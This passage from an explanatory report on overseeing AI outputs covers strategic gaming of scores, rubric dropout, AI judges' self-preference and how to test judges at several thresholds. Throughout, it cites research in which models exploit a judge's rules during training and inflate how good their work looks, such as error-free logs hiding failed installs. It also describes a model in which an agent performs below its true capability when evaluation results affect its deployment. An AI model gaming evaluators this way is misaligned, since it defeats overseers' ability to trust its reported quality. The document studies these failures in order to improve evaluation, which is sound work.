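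| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Re-estimates the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Assumes nobody games the score | 1 | 1.00 |

Repeatedly updating the weight on fresh data is much better than assuming nobody games the score, but it still gives the score too much weight. The designer does better by committing to a weight of 0.59. Once the agents have responded, she will be tempted to raise it to 0.74, which would cut her error to 0.26. But if agents expected a weight of 0.74, they would game the score more and her error would be 0.37.

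This argument works only if agents differ in gaming ability. If they all inflated their scores by the same amount, the designer could subtract it. The argument also never justifies ignoring the score completely. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) describes one way to make the commitment hold. An intermediary sees all the features but passes on only a combined score, which gives some features less weight than a straightforward prediction would. The decision maker can't undo this underweighting, and prefers the arrangement to seeing every feature.

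Something similar can happen even if a language model doesn't anticipate the judge's rule, because training can reinforce features that exploit the rule. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to make less use of a judge's verdicts. The judge marked every criterion, but the reward left out a random subset at each training step, so the model couldn't count on any one criterion. A stronger judge scored the model's answers to separate sets of questions. The results below are for Qwen3-8B.

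| | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About half left out, average over steps 400–600 | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| All criteria, best score at any point | 31.2% | 67.5% |

Leaving out criteria reduced the damage from long training, but stopping earlier would have helped more. On the science questions, the model trained on all the criteria peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the later average with half of them left out. Finding that peak required the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much to run as the training judge. The training judge's scores didn't reveal the damage; on the medical questions, they kept rising, to 72%, while the stronger judge's scores fell.

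Collecting information and acting on it are therefore separate decisions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) presents a model in which an AI agent performs at its true capability in an evaluation if the results don't affect whether it is deployed. Overseers might learn more from some evaluations if they kept the results out of training and release decisions, but they would then need other evidence for those decisions.

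### When the hidden facts determine the right verdict

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when people judge an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. Suppose she believes a log without errors means a result worth 8 on average, and a log with an error means a result worth 3. If an installation fails but its log shows no errors, its true value might be only 2. She overestimates it by 6, and training on her feedback will favor error-free logs over working software.

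The researchers call this deceptive inflation. The system scores higher by making the evaluator overestimate it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the system gives up some real value so that the evaluator won't underestimate it. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of his weekly hour with an adviser proving how much work he did, when a 15-minute summary would have left time to plan the next steps.

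They prove that training on partial observations leads to at least one of these problems if no behavior both looks best and is best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. It doesn't require the AI system to intend to deceive anyone.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaves could give correct feedback on average without seeing anything, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. Real evaluators can have wrong beliefs about the system, and training can exploit those errors.

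Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for the evaluator's limited view. In four small simulations, standard training never produced the best behavior. A method that accounted for what the simulated evaluator saw and believed produced it in three, once apparently by luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's feedback was consistent with more than one set of values, and no method could have determined which was right. The method also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, which are hard to measure in real people.

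These results are consistent with Prat's, because Prat's client doesn't see the bet but does see whether it paid off, while Lang and colleagues' evaluator can't see whether the software works. An overseer can sometimes safely hide how a system reached its result, but hiding the facts that determine whether the result is good rewards the system for looking good.

### Comparing the options

An overseer who worries about a cue can do more than show it or hide it. The table lists seven options.

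| Option | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold an item | The judge giving it too much weight | Errors that only this item would reveal |
| Record a verdict before showing more | Later material influencing the first verdict | A second verdict, and a rule for disagreements |
| Hide who wrote the output | Favoritism toward an author | The author's track record as a cue |
| Show only the relevant part of a source | Distraction and wasted reading time | Errors that depend on the rest of the source |
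| Require cited evidence | Claims with no support | Time to check that the evidence supports the claim |
| Combine judges who see different things | One judge's blind spot deciding the verdict | More judging, and often more false alarms |
| Calibrate the weights | Too much or too little weight on a useful cue | Checked cases, and new ones as the system changes |

Withholding information from an evaluator is easy, but the evaluator can't report what it is missing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if two situations look the same to an evaluator when it sees them separately, nothing in its own reports can reveal the difference. It can learn of the blind spot only from another evaluator that can tell the two apart. An overseer who withholds something should therefore have another judge review a random sample with everything included. Lang and colleagues likewise suggest mixing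 partial reviews with more expensive full ones. A company that reviews 10,000 outputs a month could fully check 5% of them, or 500.

#### Recording a verdict first

Forensic scientists have developed a procedure called sequential unmasking. An examiner records what she finds in a crime-scene sample, such as a mixture of several people's DNA, before she sees the suspect's profile. If she then reads an unclear result in a way that fits the suspect, the change is visible in the record. Prat makes a similar point about governments. Sweden releases the working papers behind a public decision only after officials have carried it out, when voters can begin to judge the results.

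Another model's earlier verdict is a good candidate for showing to an AI judge late, after the judge has given its own. GPT-4.1 sometimes gave up a correct label after seeing a wrong one. If an overseer had the judge's verdicts from before and after for every message, a person could check the cases where they differed. Those would also include cases where the other model's label corrected the judge's mistake, and these corrections would be lost if the judge never saw the label.

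Staged disclosure works better in one respect when the judge is a language model, because the overseer can get the second verdict in a fresh session. A person remembers her first verdict and may defend it. But two fresh verdicts can also differ by chance, so the overseer should first measure how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same material.

#### Hiding authorship

AI judges tend to prefer their own answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested whether hiding authorship prevents this. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave reasons for their answers. Each model then judged pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, including pairs with its own answer. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, but that answer was correct in 66%.

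When a judge's own answer was wrong, its tendency to prefer that answer correlated with its ability to recognize it (0.63). Replacing two words of the answer with synonyms made judges less likely to recognize it and less likely to wrongly choose it. The same edits had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answer, and people rated the edited and original versions as equally good, so lower quality doesn't explain the result.

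When Mahbub and Feng disguised authorship more thoroughly, by having each judge rewrite the competing answer in the judge's own style, the preference for its own wrong answers grew stronger instead of weaker, apparently because the judge now chose the answer it agreed with. Removing a name or a familiar style can reduce a judge's favoritism toward an author, but it can't stop the judge from favoring answers it agrees with.

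An overseer could use a judge that didn't write either answer. DeepSeek-V3 judged more accurately overall than the smaller Llama-4-Scout, but less accurately when the judge's own answer was wrong. This is weak evidence for preferring a weaker judge, because the researchers measured each model on its own mistakes, so the two models judged answers to different questions.

#### Excerpts and citations

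Showing a judge only the relevant part of a source can reduce accuracy very little, as Kumar and colleagues found when they cut the source to 11% of its length. That depends on how the part is chosen. In their test, a separate program chose the sentences. If the model under review chose them, and developers trained it on the verdicts, training would reward it for selecting whatever made its answer look right.

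Requiring citations carries the same risk, and a judge may credit an answer for having a citation without checking what it supports. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, 21% of the wrong credits went to answers that were on topic but didn't make the specific claim the criterion required. So a criterion such as "cites a study" is easier to satisfy without improving the answer than "cites a study that found this effect in adults". In the debates about hidden stories, a program confirmed that each quotation was genuine, and an opponent could point out what the quotation left out. An overseer who requires citations but has no opponent needs another way to find omissions.

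#### Several judges, or better weights

Judges who see different information can catch errors that the others miss. Suppose one judge sees an answer with its source and another sees it with test results. Each catches 60% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. If their errors are independent and the overseer rejects anything that either judge flags, they catch 84% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 19% of good ones, which raises balanced accuracy to 82.5%. If both judges always made the same mistakes, it would stay at 75%. Using the same model for both judges may help less than this calculation suggests, because both verdicts would share any errors that come from the model itself.

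Calibrating the weights keeps information that withholding would lose, and with enough checked cases, a small weight usually works better than none. But when verdicts become training signals, the weight that best fits past data may be too high. Yang and colleagues tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's current answers, and the model did worse than with ordinary weights. This isn't surprising, since the method put more pressure on the criteria that already had the most influence. Frankel and Kartik recommend the opposite for data that agents can manipulate.

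*CARE* (2026) proposes updating the criteria during training by rewriting those a model has learned to exploit and adding new ones for problems the existing ones miss. This could repair a criterion that would otherwise have to be dropped, but someone first has to notice the problem.

### A two-by-two test

The best way to choose between these options is to test them on the overseer's own outputs. Suppose a company has 500 checked items and two judges, one weaker and one stronger. Each judge reviews every item twice in separate sessions, once with only the answer and once with the answer and its reasoning. That makes 2,000 verdicts. The results might look like this:

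| | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge | 70% | 64% |
| Stronger judge | 75% | 80% |

Each row tests the same-judge claim. Seeing the reasoning lowers the weaker judge's accuracy by six points and raises the stronger judge's by five. Each column tests the weaker-judge claim, which is false in both here.

Using the same items for all four conditions makes the comparison more precise, because two sets of verdicts can differ in accuracy only on items where the verdicts themselves differ. If a share D of the verdicts differ, and the difference in accuracy is small, the standard error of that difference is approximately

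√(D / number of items)

When verdicts differ on 20% of 500 items, the standard error is √(0.20/500) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The weaker judge's six-point loss is three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A two-point loss could easily be chance. If the company had used a different set of 500 items for each condition, the standard error would have been nearly 3 points.

The company may also want to know whether the reasoning affects the two judges differently. In the table, the two effects differ by 11 points. The standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points if the errors in the two effects are unrelated, so measuring it to within 2 points would take about 1,000 items.

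The mix of good and bad outputs also affects the standard error. If verdicts differ on 20% of both kinds, the standard error for a difference in balanced accuracy is still 2 points with 250 good outputs and 250 bad ones. With 475 good and 25 bad, it is about 4.6 points, because half of the result depends on the 25 bad outputs. The company should therefore include extra bad outputs in the test if it can find them.

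### Why one acceptance threshold is not enough

Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix of good and bad outputs, but it still depends on the judge's threshold for accepting an answer. Suppose a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100. Correct answers average 60 and wrong ones 40, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13.3. Now suppose the only effect of seeing the reasoning is to raise every score by 10 points. The table shows the judge's balanced accuracy at four thresholds.

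| Accept if the score is at least | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 72% | 61% |
| 50 | 77% | 72% |
| 60 | 72% | 77% |
| 70 | 61% | 72% |

A company that tested only a threshold of 50 would conclude that the reasoning makes the judge worse, and one that tested only 60 would conclude that it helps. In fact the judge is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both conditions. If the best threshold with the reasoning gives the same result as the best threshold without it, the company should move the threshold instead of hiding the reasoning. (It should choose the threshold on one set of items and measure the result on another, since the best of several thresholds will look a little too good on the items used to choose it.)

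In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the general case for comparing judges at more than one threshold. They measured how seven AI judges responded to small edits, such as changes to scientific claims. The verdict should have stayed the same when an edit changed only the format, word order or formality, and should have changed when an edit made a claim broader or more certain than the evidence allowed. Three people, who didn't know which version was the original, decided which edits really changed the claim.

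The judges changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered, though they looked reliable on harmless edits, keeping the same verdict after 94.5% of them. They were especially likely to miss added certainty. They changed their verdict after 21% of edits that removed a word such as "may", compared with 44.5% of edits that broadened a claim, for instance by changing "some" to "all".

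A judge that never changed its verdict would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would score the reverse. Both would average 50%, although they fail in different ways. Balanced accuracy has the same limitation, so the company should separately report the share of good outputs accepted and the share of bad outputs rejected, since a hospital may care much more about one than the other.

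Chen and colleagues also prove that one judge, at its usual threshold, can catch more of the important changes than another and still be worse at every comparable setting. They therefore asked each judge for a graded score, applied the thresholds themselves, and compared the judges at thresholds where they were about equally steady on harmless edits. An overseer can do this even with a commercial model whose internal workings are hidden.

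The test items can also contain unintended cues. The makers of RewardBench, a public set of paired responses, tried to stop judges from benefiting from a preference for long answers by making sure that the correct response was never longer than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter response was then correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that simply preferred short answers would beat chance. The company can check for such cues by scoring a few simple rules, such as "choose the shorter answer", on its 500 items before it tests any judges.

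If the company then trains a model on the winning judge's verdicts, it should repeat the two-by-two test on the trained model's new outputs. Yang and colleagues checked theirs every 20 training steps, and the stronger judge's score on the medical questions began to fall after step 240.
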